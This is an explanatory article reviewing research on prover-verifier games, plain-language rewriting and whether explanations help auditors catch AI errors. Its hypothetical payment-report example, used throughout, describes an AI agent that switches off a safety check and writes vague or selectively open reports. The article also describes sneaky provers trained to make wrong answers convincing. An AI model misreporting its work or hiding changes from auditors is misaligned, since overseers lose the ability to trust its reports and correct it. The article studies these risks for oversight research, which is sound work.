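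The 22.3 percent for the ordinary game probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee's version differed from Kirchner and colleagues' in its models, its prompts and parts of its training method. Its prover also had to write a finished proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the gap. If so, an ordinary prover allowed to work through the problem first might have lost much less.

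To count as "faithful" here, a translation only has to give the same final answer as the solver. The prompt also instructs the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does, so a translation could get a perfect score with an invented account of how the solver reached its answer.

One of the published samples has a more basic fault, a missing step. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get a total of 168. Before training, the translator included this addition. After eight rounds, it starts with the 42 books, multiplies by three to get 126, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126, which follows from those steps better than the correct answer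 does.

Kim and Lee describe the shorter translation as getting "straight to the point". It is easy to read, but it leaves out the step the auditor most needs. The game doesn't directly penalise such gaps because the score depends on the final answer. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 by itself may not need the missing line, but then it is redoing the work, which an auditor usually can't do.

The reward creates another problem when the solver is wrong. The translator must keep the wrong answer, and training compares four attempts at each translation. An attempt that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −2. An attempt that it finds more convincing than average gets a negative reward equal to its distance above the average in standard deviations. With four attempts, that distance can't exceed about 1.7, so this penalty is always the smaller one. The worst reward therefore goes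 to the translations that make the error easiest to see, which are the ones an auditor would most want to reward. The best reward goes to a translation that is slightly more convincing than average. Kim and Lee's theory relies on the verifier to catch these cases, which a perfect verifier would do.

They ran no tests with human readers, so nobody knows whether the translations help people judge the answers. The split is still a sensible design, since it doesn't constrain how the solver reasons. It would be more useful to an auditor if the reward also required each step of the translation to follow from the one before and to appear in the solver's solution.

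### Beyond grade-school maths

Hammond and Adam-Day trained models to play several such games about computer code. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini acted as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program matched its written description. They took human-written solutions to programming problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them. The typical bug changed seven characters.

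Every game made the verifier somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The two best games produced gains of around 11 percent. They let the verifier question either one prover or two that could not communicate, over several turns, whereas in Kirchner and colleagues' game the verifier reads one solution and decides. The gains may be partly due to a weak comparison, because the verifier trained alone accepted too few programs and did much better after the researchers corrected its training. They did not test whether the provers' messages helped human readers.

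Real auditors also make mistakes, which the classical theory ignores. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends completeness and soundness to allow for this. In one example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking 50 at random finds the fault 25 percent of the time, and checking 100 finds it 50 percent of the time. But if the organiser wrongly fails a requirement that is met in 1 percent of checks, a perfect schedule passes 50 checks only 61 percent of the time, and 100 checks only 37 percent.

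Asking an auditor to check more details therefore has a drawback, even if each detail is easy to read. An explanation helps more if it directs the auditor to a few checks that would probably expose an error. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model acted as the auditor on difficult science questions and other expert-level questions. It rejected most of the arguments for deliberately wrong answers. But the answers it accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

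More capable models don't automatically produce evidence that a checker will accept. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 100 tasks in which a program checked their proofs under strict rules. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average. A closer look at 40 tasks that required several rounds of exchange with the checker showed that the model had found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed, which an auditor who saw only the rejections would not have known.

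Other papers reuse parts of the game for different purposes. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to put errors into reasoning steps so that a critic can practise finding them. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) pairs a classifier with a helpful prover and an adversarial one, and lets the classifier decline to answer, which keeps it from being confidently wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a method that comes closer to setting a reading level. A teacher model is rewarded for explanations that lead a student model to the correct solution. It is also penalised for any word to which the student assigns a very low probability, given the question and the explanation so far, which discourages leaps that the student could not follow. But the teacher only ever explains correct solutions, so the method rewards something like completeness but not soundness,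 and the student gets no practice at rejecting wrong solutions.

### Checkable without a reading level

These games reward a solution for being judged correctly, and a clear structure tends to follow, although none of the games sets a vocabulary list or a grade limit. In OpenAI's example about the age of Shawna's father, the original model writes, "Subsequently this implies that Shawna's father is currently" 45. After five rounds, the prover writes what it is about to calculate, repeats the fact it needs, and then does one multiplication. The new solution uses simpler words but is longer.

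The extra length is useful because each line gives the reader everything needed to check it. Similarly, McNamara and colleagues found that biology students who knew little did best when the text spelled out its connections. A rule that rewarded brevity would discourage this kind of detail. The prompt also told the prover to explain each step in detail, however, so the game was only part of the cause.

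A small language model is also a poor substitute for some human readers. It makes more reasoning mistakes than a large model but has probably seen most technical words many times, whereas a person without a background in payments may reason well but not know the terms. The verifier might have no difficulty with "Deferred to downstream reconciliation", from Version A of the payment report, in which case training would not discourage the prover from using it. The contractors' results don't show whether this happens, because grade-school maths has hardly any jargon. A developer who wants explanations for non-specialists would probably need a separate limit on vocabulary, or a verifier that has difficulty with the same words as those readers.

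To train an agent's reports this way, a developer could set up practice jobs where it knows the facts. The agent would switch off the check on unusual payments in some jobs and leave it on in others. The verifier would read the report and answer a fixed question, such as whether an unusual payment can now go out before anyone reviews it. The developer would reward the helpful agent when the verifier answered correctly, and the sneaky agent when the verifier answered wrongly.

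Version C, which says only that the system handles errors better, would get the helpful agent a low score, because the sneaky agent could write it too. Version B would score well because it answers the question. But the agent would learn to be open only about what the questions cover. If every question in training were about the payment check, a report that didn't mention a deleted backup would get full marks.

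## How much content is lost when a model is told to write plainly?

A limit on vocabulary doesn't by itself limit what a writer can say. A writer who can't use "reconciliation" can write "comparing the two sets of payment records", which takes seven words instead of one. But if there is also a limit on length, the writer may have to leave something out. Version B of the payment report takes 17 words to say that the check is off and that another team looks at the payments the next day. With a limit of ten words, the writer could keep "I turned off the check that stops odd payments" but would have to leave out the other team's review.

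### What a smaller vocabulary costs in principle

A counting argument puts a number on this trade-off. If a writer has a vocabulary of *V* words, there are *V* choices for each word of a text, so there are *V*<sup>*n*</sup> possible texts of *n* words. A text of that length can therefore carry at most

*n* × log<sub>2</sub>(*V*) bits,

where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows up to 15.61 bits per word, and a vocabulary of 1,000 allows up to 9.97. A writer with the smaller vocabulary needs 15.61 ÷ 9.97, or about 1.57, times as many words to reach the same ceiling. A 100-word report would grow to about 157 words. If the report had to stay at 100 words, its ceiling would fall by 36 percent.

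This is a limit on how much information a text can carry, and it is a poor guide to how much a real text will lose. Nearly all possible word sequences are gibberish, so real English carries far less than the limit. Most words in an ordinary report are already common, so a plain rewrite has to replace only some of the words.

A rule can also remove much of an answer's content while barely reducing its capacity. Banning the word "the" from a vocabulary of 50,000 lowers the capacity of a 500-word answer by only about 0.014 bits. But when researchers gave language models that rule, the answers became much less informative.

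### Small wording rules, large losses

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave chat models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work and how to prepare for a job interview. They then asked each question again with a trivial rule added. The eight rules banned commas, colons, semicolons, bullet points, the word "the", connecting words such as "however", or one of two combinations of these. GPT-4o read the answers with and without the rule side by side and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, meaning how thoroughly it covered the topic. All seven models did worse with the rules:

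| Model | Average loss of comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 34.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.1% |

The paper gives the range as 14 to 48 percent because a second judge, GPT-4o mini, found a smaller loss for Mistral. Ten people with graduate training in science or engineering also compared answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers had followed a rule. They found losses of 17 percent for Mistral, 27 percent for the smaller Llama and 47 percent for Qwen-2.5.

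These models are all well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may handle such rules better. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent the loss, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more content than the 8-billion one.

The answers written under the rules were also much shorter. To check whether they had lost information or only excess words, the researchers had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of the original answers and look for each claim in the matching answer written under the rules. Only 49.8 percent of the claims appeared in the matching answers, which were 49.0 percent as long as the originals.

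The true loss is probably less than half, though. A model that answers an open question twice will make somewhat different points each time, and this count treats every changed point as lost. Mistral's answers without bullet points contained only 59 percent of the original claims, but they were 5 percent longer, and GPT-4o rated them only 3 percent less comprehensive. Mistral seems mostly to have swapped some claims for others. A fairer test would also count how many claims survive when a model answers the same question twice with no rule.

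The loss of content is clearer in other cases. For example, when Qwen-2.5 couldn't use commas, it kept 34 percent of the claims and 11 percent of the length.

### Telling a model to write plainly

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested instructions a company might actually use. One asked for a reading level suited to a general audience, with everyday words, short sentences, and no technical jargon or acronyms. Under this instruction, comprehensiveness fell by 33 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 50 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o chose the original answer in every comparison.

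The researchers call these figures partly confounded because a model that has to avoid all jargon is supposed to leave out some technical detail. The figures combine this intended loss with any unintended loss.

Another instruction in the same study told the models not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", which has no bearing on the content. Qwen's answers still shrank from 448 words to 113 and lost 40 percent of their comprehensiveness. Much of Qwen's 50 percent loss under the plainness instruction may therefore have come from getting an extra instruction of any kind. Llama lost only 18 percent under the rule about openings, so the demand for plainness may explain more of its loss.

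An answer can become less comprehensive by losing examples and side points and still contain the fact an auditor needs. In *RepQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the important facts survive. They asked models 533 common health questions and told them to answer at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6, without medical jargon. GPT-4o mini then used each response to answer a multiple-choice question that the researchers had based on a reference answer.

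Of the two small models from the previous experiment, only Qwen-2.5-7B did worse with the grade-6 instruction. Its answers led to the right option 85 percent of the time with no reading level set and 74 percent of the time with the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B's figure rose slightly, from 76 to 78 percent.

Some stronger models wrote far more plainly than others without losing more of the key facts. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more plainly than the target, at grades 3 to 5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at about grades 8 to 9. Answers from o4-mini led to the right option 84 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because this compares different models, it can't show how either would have done at another reading level, but answers written at a very low grade can keep most of the key facts.

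Qiu and colleagues then trained small models, rewarding them for writing near a sixth-grade reading level and avoiding medical terms. Llama's accuracy fell from 78 percent with the instruction alone to 71 percent after the most effective version of this training. Qwen's rose from 74 to 80 percent, but remained below the 85 percent it had reached when no reading level was specified. In one answer about cholesterol drugs, the trained model kept statins, the best-known type, but merged the other types into one vague sentence.

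The reward could not penalise this directly. It was based on the grade, the share of medical terms and a penalty for trivial answers, and the training questions had no reference answers. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proposes a separate check on content, so that a model can't reach its readability target by removing information.

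Panigrahi and August provide some evidence on newer models. They also counted the facts in the versions that their models wrote for five levels of expertise. With each step down in expertise, GPT-5.1's answer was almost always shorter, and it contained fewer facts 71 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the step. These percentages don't show how much was lost, because a version that dropped one fact out of fifty would count the same as one that dropped half of them.

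### Write first, then rewrite

Models can often keep more content if they write the full answer before applying the rule. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this with ten questions and two of their rules, the bans on commas and on the word "the". They compared answers the model wrote under the rule from the start with answers it wrote freely and then rewrote to follow the rule.

Llama's answers kept 49 percent of their original length when it was given the rule at the start, but 96 percent when it rewrote a finished answer. The figures were 52 and 91 percent for Mistral, and 13 and 59 percent for Qwen. For example, Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines had seven numbered steps and 402 words. When told at the start to avoid the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. When it rewrote the unrestricted answer without that word, it kept all seven steps and used 323 words.

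The researchers conclude that the models could write full answers under the rules but settled on short ones too early. As further evidence, they estimated the length of each answer from the model's internal activity just before it wrote the first word. In five chat models, these estimates explained between 51 and 94 percent of the variation in length. The researchers also gave the rules to three models that had not yet had the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. The rules had small and uneven effects on these models, and one improved slightly. The tendency to settle on short answers therefore seems to come from that training. But these three models also wrote worse answers without the rules, so their answers had less room to get worse.

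Rewriting may have had an unfair advantage in this test, because its prompt told the model to stay comprehensive and the prompt that combined the question with the rule did not. The researchers also measured recovery in words, not claims, and they did not try rewriting with the plain-language instruction. That instruction would be a harder test than a ban on commas, because plain replacements for technical terms tend to be longer, while a model can avoid commas by moving a few full stops.

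Even so, writing a full version before the plain one has a second advantage for auditing, which it shares with Kim and Lee's split between a solver and a translator. The full version still exists after the rewrite, so a person or another model can compare the two and list what is missing, which isn't possible if the model writes plainly from the start.

### Would an auditor notice?

Readers who see only the shorter answer may not realize that anything is missing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge Llama's answers. It rated answers that followed a rule 23.4 percent lower on average when it compared them side by side with answers that didn't, but only 3.5 percent lower when it scored each answer alone. For answers without bullet points, the loss was 12.9 percent side by side and zero alone.

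The two methods measured slightly different things. The side-by-side figure is for comprehensiveness, while the separate score also included clarity and helpfulness, which a short answer can do well on. Seeing two answers together may also make a judge exaggerate the difference. But the researchers' explanation is plausible. Each sentence in the shorter answers was usually accurate and well formed, so nothing in them looked wrong.

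An auditor normally sees only one version of a report, like a judge who sees only one answer, so the auditor's approval is poor evidence that a plain report is complete. Whether plain reports help auditors catch errors is a separate question. To find out how much content its plain-language instruction removes, a company would have to generate some reports both with and without the instruction and compare them.

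### Which details go first?

Medicine is the best place to look for patterns in what gets lost, because researchers have long written plain summaries of medical studies for patients. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify 104 summaries of clinical trials. Three annotators with linguistic training compared the versions and wrote 1,000 questions that could be answered from the original but not from the simplified text.

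Of the questions, 74 percent were about details that GPT-4 had made vague, and the other 26 percent were about details that it had deleted. For example, one trial found that an exercise improved the function of an arm artery, but the simplified text said that it improved "arm function". This broader claim could be false even though the original is true. An auditor may find vagueness harder to spot than deletion, because the text still mentions the topic. Version C of the payment report is vague in the same way.

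The simplified texts were only about 13 percent shorter than the originals, so brevity can't be the main reason for the losses. About 42 percent of the losses were in the methods part of the summary, and under 4 percent were in the conclusions. The most common questions were about how the researchers had done something, followed by what exactly a term referred to, and then quantities. The annotators looked for details that would matter to a patient rather than every missing number, so the count probably understates how many numbers were lost.

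Human writers leave out similar things. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a plain-language summary with each review and sets standards for its content. Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues checked 1,738 of these summaries in *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* (2016). Where the review had found any studies, 91 percent of the summaries gave the number of studies and 77 percent gave the number of participants. But only 56 percent addressed the quality of the studies, and only 15 percent described the people who took part. Just 0.7 percent used GRADE, the system the standards required for rating the quality of the evidence. Most summaries had room for more, since 76 percent were shorter than the recommended 400 words.

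Some content is lost because the model is instructed to remove it. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system that simplifies medical texts. Its prompt tells a model to use common words while keeping the same meaning and about the same length, which leaves less room for content, as the counting argument implies. The model must also keep the number of studies and participants but remove statistics such as confidence intervals, so readers can't see how far off an estimate might be.

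A plain-language summary usually keeps the main conclusion, at least when a person writes it. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries* compared the two kinds of summary for 275 Cochrane reviews of cancer treatments. In all but seven pairs, the two summaries agreed on what the evidence showed and how conclusive it was. In *Do Cochrane summaries help student midwives understand the findings*, 813 students read either a plain summary or a scientific abstract and were asked to choose the statement that best described the findings. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, whether the review's findings were clear or uncertain.

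A plain summary may contain everything that matters to a patient and still be a poor basis for an audit, because an auditor needs the details of the method to judge the conclusion.

Readers are unlikely to complain about lost detail. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model had sometimes replaced exact terms, such as "NP-hard", with less precise paraphrases.

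Better models, or better knowledge of the reader, may reduce the problem. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Cochrane's expert-written summaries with plain summaries that GPT-5.2 wrote for individual readers. Each of the 50 readers first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the study, and GPT-5.2 used these to decide what to explain. Readers understood more with the personalised summaries. Some of the gain may have come from the conversation with the chatbot, and practice could also have helped, because everyone read the expert-written summaries before the personalised ones. The comprehension questions also left out details of method, which simplification removes most often. Chan and colleagues also warn that personalising a summary can make a model more likely to invent facts or reinforce what the reader already believes.

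### Claims that become too broad

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models, the newest from early 2025. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader than the original did:

- It turns a result about certain people into a statement about a whole group, as in "parental warmth is protective".
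- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one study becomes what happens in general.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, taken at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It did not affect their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but left out the placebo comparison, the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. The summary also wasn't plain, since it kept the phrase "glycaemic control".

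Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad claims. Depending on the prompt, 76 to 93 of Llama 3.3 70B's 100 summaries did. The range was 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contained a broad claim.

This test is strict because it counts changing "reduced" to "reduces" as a broader claim, even though the wider evidence would sometimes justify the change. But experts who summarised the same medical articles for doctors mostly avoided such changes. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models use too many general claims because they overrate their credibility.

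Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries but not for plain language, so their results are about shortening a text rather than simplifying it. Requiring a report to be both plain and short would risk losing content in both ways.

When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim roughly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that prompt. Making the models' output less random cut the odds by 76 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers could make models report results in the past tense.

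The past tense would suit an agent's reports too. Suppose an agent tries 40 test payments and writes, "The second team caught every bad payment in my test." A shorter version might read, "The second team catches every bad payment." That is also easy to read, but it covers all payments, and the agent tested only 40.

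## Do plainer explanations help a checker catch errors, or make wrong answers easier to believe?

An overly broad claim does harm only if the auditor believes it. An auditor who reads "The second team catches every bad payment" might ask how the agent knows, or might accept the sentence because it is short and clear. Zhu and colleagues measured how well explanations help AI judges catch errors. In one test, a model had rewritten the explanations in a "simplified" style.

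### Scoring an explanation

Their error-verifiability score averages a judge's accuracy over four groups, split by whether the answer is right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly without an explanation. Suppose an auditor judges 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These invented figures compare a detailed explanation with a plainer one:

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with detailed version | Judged correctly with plainer version |
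|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted at first | 10 | 4 (0.40) | 2 (0.20) |
| Wrong, rejected at first | 10 | 8 (0.80) | 7 (0.70) |
| Right, rejected at first | 20 | 12 (0.60) | 16 (0.80) |
| Right, accepted at first | 60 | 54 (0.90) | 60 (1.00) |

The detailed version scores (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90) ÷ 4, or 0.675. The plainer version scores (0.20 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 1.00) ÷ 4, which is also 0.675.

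Ordinary accuracy rises from 78 to 85 percent with the plainer version, but the auditor catches only 9 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12. The plainer version has made the auditor more trusting of right and wrong answers alike. The balanced score doesn't rise with this extra trust, but the three additional missed errors appear only in the separate figures for the two groups of wrong answers.

The judges in the study were three small commercial models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They assessed answers to 200 questions from each of five tests. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH500 (competition maths), MMLU and MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to draw confident false answers from models).

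The judges could reason in writing before deciding when they saw only an answer, but had to decide at once when they also saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues chose this setup because it agreed best with human judgements, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. A judge might catch an error when it sees only the answer, then miss it when the explanation is added, only because it had no chance to reason first. Comparisons between two explanations of the same answer are safer because the judge works under the same conditions each time.

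### Do better models make their errors easier to catch?

Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Accuracy rose sharply (Tulu went from 32 to 88 percent on GSM8K, for example), but they concluded that error verifiability did not consistently improve.

The detailed results are slightly more favorable to training. Between the first and last stages, the score rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.13. But nearly all of the rise came from judges accepting right answers more often. They got no better overall at rejecting wrong ones, which is what an auditor needs most.

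Tulu's errors on GSM8K became harder to catch after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Before this training, Tulu's explanations led judges to reject 72 percent of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, compared with 60 percent afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training polishes both right and wrong answers, which removes clues to the errors. More generally, training on human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. But Tulu's accuracy also rose from 66 to 82 percent during this training, so the remaining errors were probably on harder problems.

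Across seven finished models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 78 percent of answers right and scored 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 got 96 percent right and scored 0.569. When judges read DeepSeek-V3's explanations, they missed about three quarters of the wrong answers they had caught without the explanations.

That figure is less alarming than it looks because DeepSeek-V3 made few errors, so the figure reflects a small number of probably difficult problems and judges who no longer had a chance to think. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Qwen3, one of the paper's four "frontier" models, has only 8 billion parameters. The safer conclusion is that developers can't count on the remaining errors of more accurate models being easier to catch.

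### The "simplified" explanations

Rewriting an explanation while keeping the answer fixed prevents question difficulty from skewing the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had Tulu rewrite explanations by three models in three styles: numbered steps, professional prose and the simplified style. The table gives the change in score for the simplified style.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
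|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.080 | −0.059 | −0.058 |
| MATH500 | +0.002 | −0.017 | +0.020 |
| MMLU | +0.043 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.026 | +0.002 | −0.011 |

On GSM8K, simplification made the answers harder to judge for all three models. The other two styles also lowered every GSM8K score, by 0.015 to 0.047, but simplification had the worst effect. On the other tests, its effects were mostly small and went in both directions.

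The losses on GSM8K came mostly from answers the judges had misjudged on their own, where a good explanation matters most. With Llama's original explanations, judges rejected 56 percent of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, compared with 37 percent with the simplified ones. They also accepted fewer of the right answers they had at first doubted, 67 percent instead of 81. Simplification seems to have removed information the judges needed, because if it had only made the text more persuasive, they would have accepted more of those right answers. The same pattern appeared with the other two models.

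This supports the idea that an explanation's detail carries content, but it doesn't test plain language. Although the paper describes the prompt as simplifying language, the prompt only instructs the model to be concise by cutting restatements, filler phrases and repeated values while keeping every step and number. It includes no instruction to use common words or shorter sentences.

The repeated values may have helped the judges, like the facts that OpenAI's prover restated just before using them. Tulu, a small model, may also have dropped steps it was told to keep.

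Simplification also has little room to help on GSM8K, because its problems contain hardly any jargon. It has more room to help in Version A of the payment report, where it could replace "deferred to downstream reconciliation", which a non-specialist can't test.

Choosing shorter answers had mixed effects. In another part of the study, Zhu and colleagues picked the shortest of five MATH500 answers instead of a random one. The score fell by 0.104 for Tulu and rose by 0.051 for OLMo. This comparison is less controlled than rewriting, because the shortest answer may also reach a different result.

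### Rewriting with outside information

Two other kinds of rewriting did help, and both gave the judge something that the original explanation lacked.

For maths, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and noted where they disagreed. It then rewrote the explanation, keeping the final answer but marking the doubtful steps. This raised the score in all six maths comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.083. The method did not work reliably on factual questions, and on TruthfulQA it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069. Zhu and colleagues suspect that contradictions are a good sign of error in a calculation, but that each factual claim needs its own check.

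For factual questions, the researchers therefore used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fact-check each claim in the explanation. The rewrite included a visible note beside any claim that the fact-checker found false or could not verify. Scores rose in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.086. These gains are smaller than one might expect, given that the notes could mark false claims for the judge.

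Zhu and colleagues rewrote small models' least confident answers in uncertain language, but this achieved little. They varied the share of answers rewritten from none to all, and the best result usually came at one of those extremes, with a gain typically below 0.02. The models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were wrong. A rule requiring an agent to state its doubts plainly would have the same weakness if the agent's confidence were just as unreliable.

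For the payment report, a test that someone else ran would serve as outside information. If the auditor could see from it that a suspicious trial payment had left the system before anyone reviewed it, even Version C would do less harm.

### What human readers did

Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with 19 university students, who judged answers to 40 MATH500 problems of moderate difficulty. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's original explanation. They judged 83.6 percent correctly without explanations and 80.9 percent with them.

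The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The students had also passed a maths screening test and had up to four minutes per answer. That was probably long enough to solve many of the problems themselves, whereas an auditor usually can't redo the work.

When the AI judges had to respond at once, they were right 55.0 percent of the time from the answer alone and 84.8 percent with the explanation. Explanations therefore seem to help most when readers would otherwise be guessing. The students never saw the simplified versions, so the finding that simplification hurt on GSM8K applies only to AI judges.

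### When checking becomes easier

The best case for plain explanations comes from experiments in which a clearer format made an error easier to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, or how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

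One theory is that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. In an experiment with mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest ones, 50 squares by 50, if they could also see the AI's path highlighted. In small mazes, which they could solve at a glance, the highlighting made no detectable difference. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

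The most useful comparison for a plain-language requirement is between the highlighted path and written directions, such as "left, up, right". Both describe the same route, but the directions take much more work to follow. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written directions than with the highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. The researchers recruited the written-directions group separately, so the comparison is a little less secure. Still, it suggests that an explanation can contain everything needed to expose an error and not help, because checking it is too tiring. An auditor with thirty reports written like Version A faces the same problem.

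These explanations, however, exposed the AI's errors unusually clearly, because its path went through a wall whenever it was wrong. In one version the line turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. An AI trying to hide an error would not draw a path through a wall. Version C is more like a maze with no path drawn on it.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In five tasks the explanation let the person verify the answer, and the pair did better in all five. The pair also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok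 and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, so an independent reviewer might have found a weaker link between verifiability and better decisions.

Most of the unsuccessful explanations listed the inputs that had most influenced the AI. Such a list can be readable and faithful without showing whether the answer is right. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and point to its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer concluded that the film was terrible.

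Suppose the maze instead had three exits, and the question was which is nearest. A highlighted path to one exit is easy to follow, but it can't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, an agent's statement "I chose the safest option" is plain, but an auditor can't test it without knowing the other options.

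Fok and Weld also draw on research into how groups recognise a correct solution. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos identified four conditions for this. The group needs a shared language and enough information, members who couldn't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who solved it must have the ability, time and motivation to demonstrate the solution. Plain wording helps most with the shared language. It can't supply missing information, and an agent that is hiding something lacks the motivation to demonstrate its solution.

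A change of layout can also make checking easier without removing any of the reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to GSM8K problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive versions that showed the steps as highlighted text, simple code or a diagram, with colour-coded numbers and a summary of the problem. Students judged 73.5 percent of the solutions correctly with ordinary text and 80.6 to 85.6 percent with the interactive versions.

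Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, though, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, higher than any group's average. A layout that only made students more suspicious would also have looked like an improvement. Students found the faulty step 66.1 percent of the time with ordinary text and 85.2 percent with the diagram, which is better evidence because suspicion alone doesn't help them find it. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake, but the differences between text and diagram are large.

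Zhu and colleagues designed their numbered-steps style partly in response to this result, but the style lowered the score on GSM8K for all three models. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues built every layout from the same marked-up solution, whereas Tulu rewrote the text and may have changed its content. AI judges also read plain text and gain nothing from colours or diagrams. A developer who wants to help human auditors may therefore do better to change a report's layout than to have a model reword it.

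### Why easy reading can mislead

An explanation that is easy to check can also make readers feel they don't need to check it. Researchers who study popular science call one form of this the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people read arguments for medical claims, written either in technical terms or in familiar words. People who read the easy version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert. The medical questions were equally complicated in both versions, so the readers had no good reason for the extra confidence.

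The effect may depend on what readers already believe. In a 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues tested 43 German students who were convinced that humans cause climate change. When a text supported that view, students agreed with its claim more if the text was easy (an average of 5.63 out of 7, versus 4.79 for difficult texts) and had less desire to consult an expert (3.88 versus 4.86). When a text attributed climate change to natural causes, its difficulty made no significant difference to students' agreement or their desire to consult an expert.

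If auditors react the same way, plain wording would help an agent that hides a problem but not one that admits it. Most auditors probably expect an explanation like "I made the system handle errors better", so stating it simply could make it more believable. Simplicity wouldn't do the same for "I turned off the check that stops odd payments", because that doesn't fit their expectations. This extrapolates a long way from 43 students reading about the climate, but an experimenter could test it directly by telling some auditors beforehand that the agent had caused trouble.

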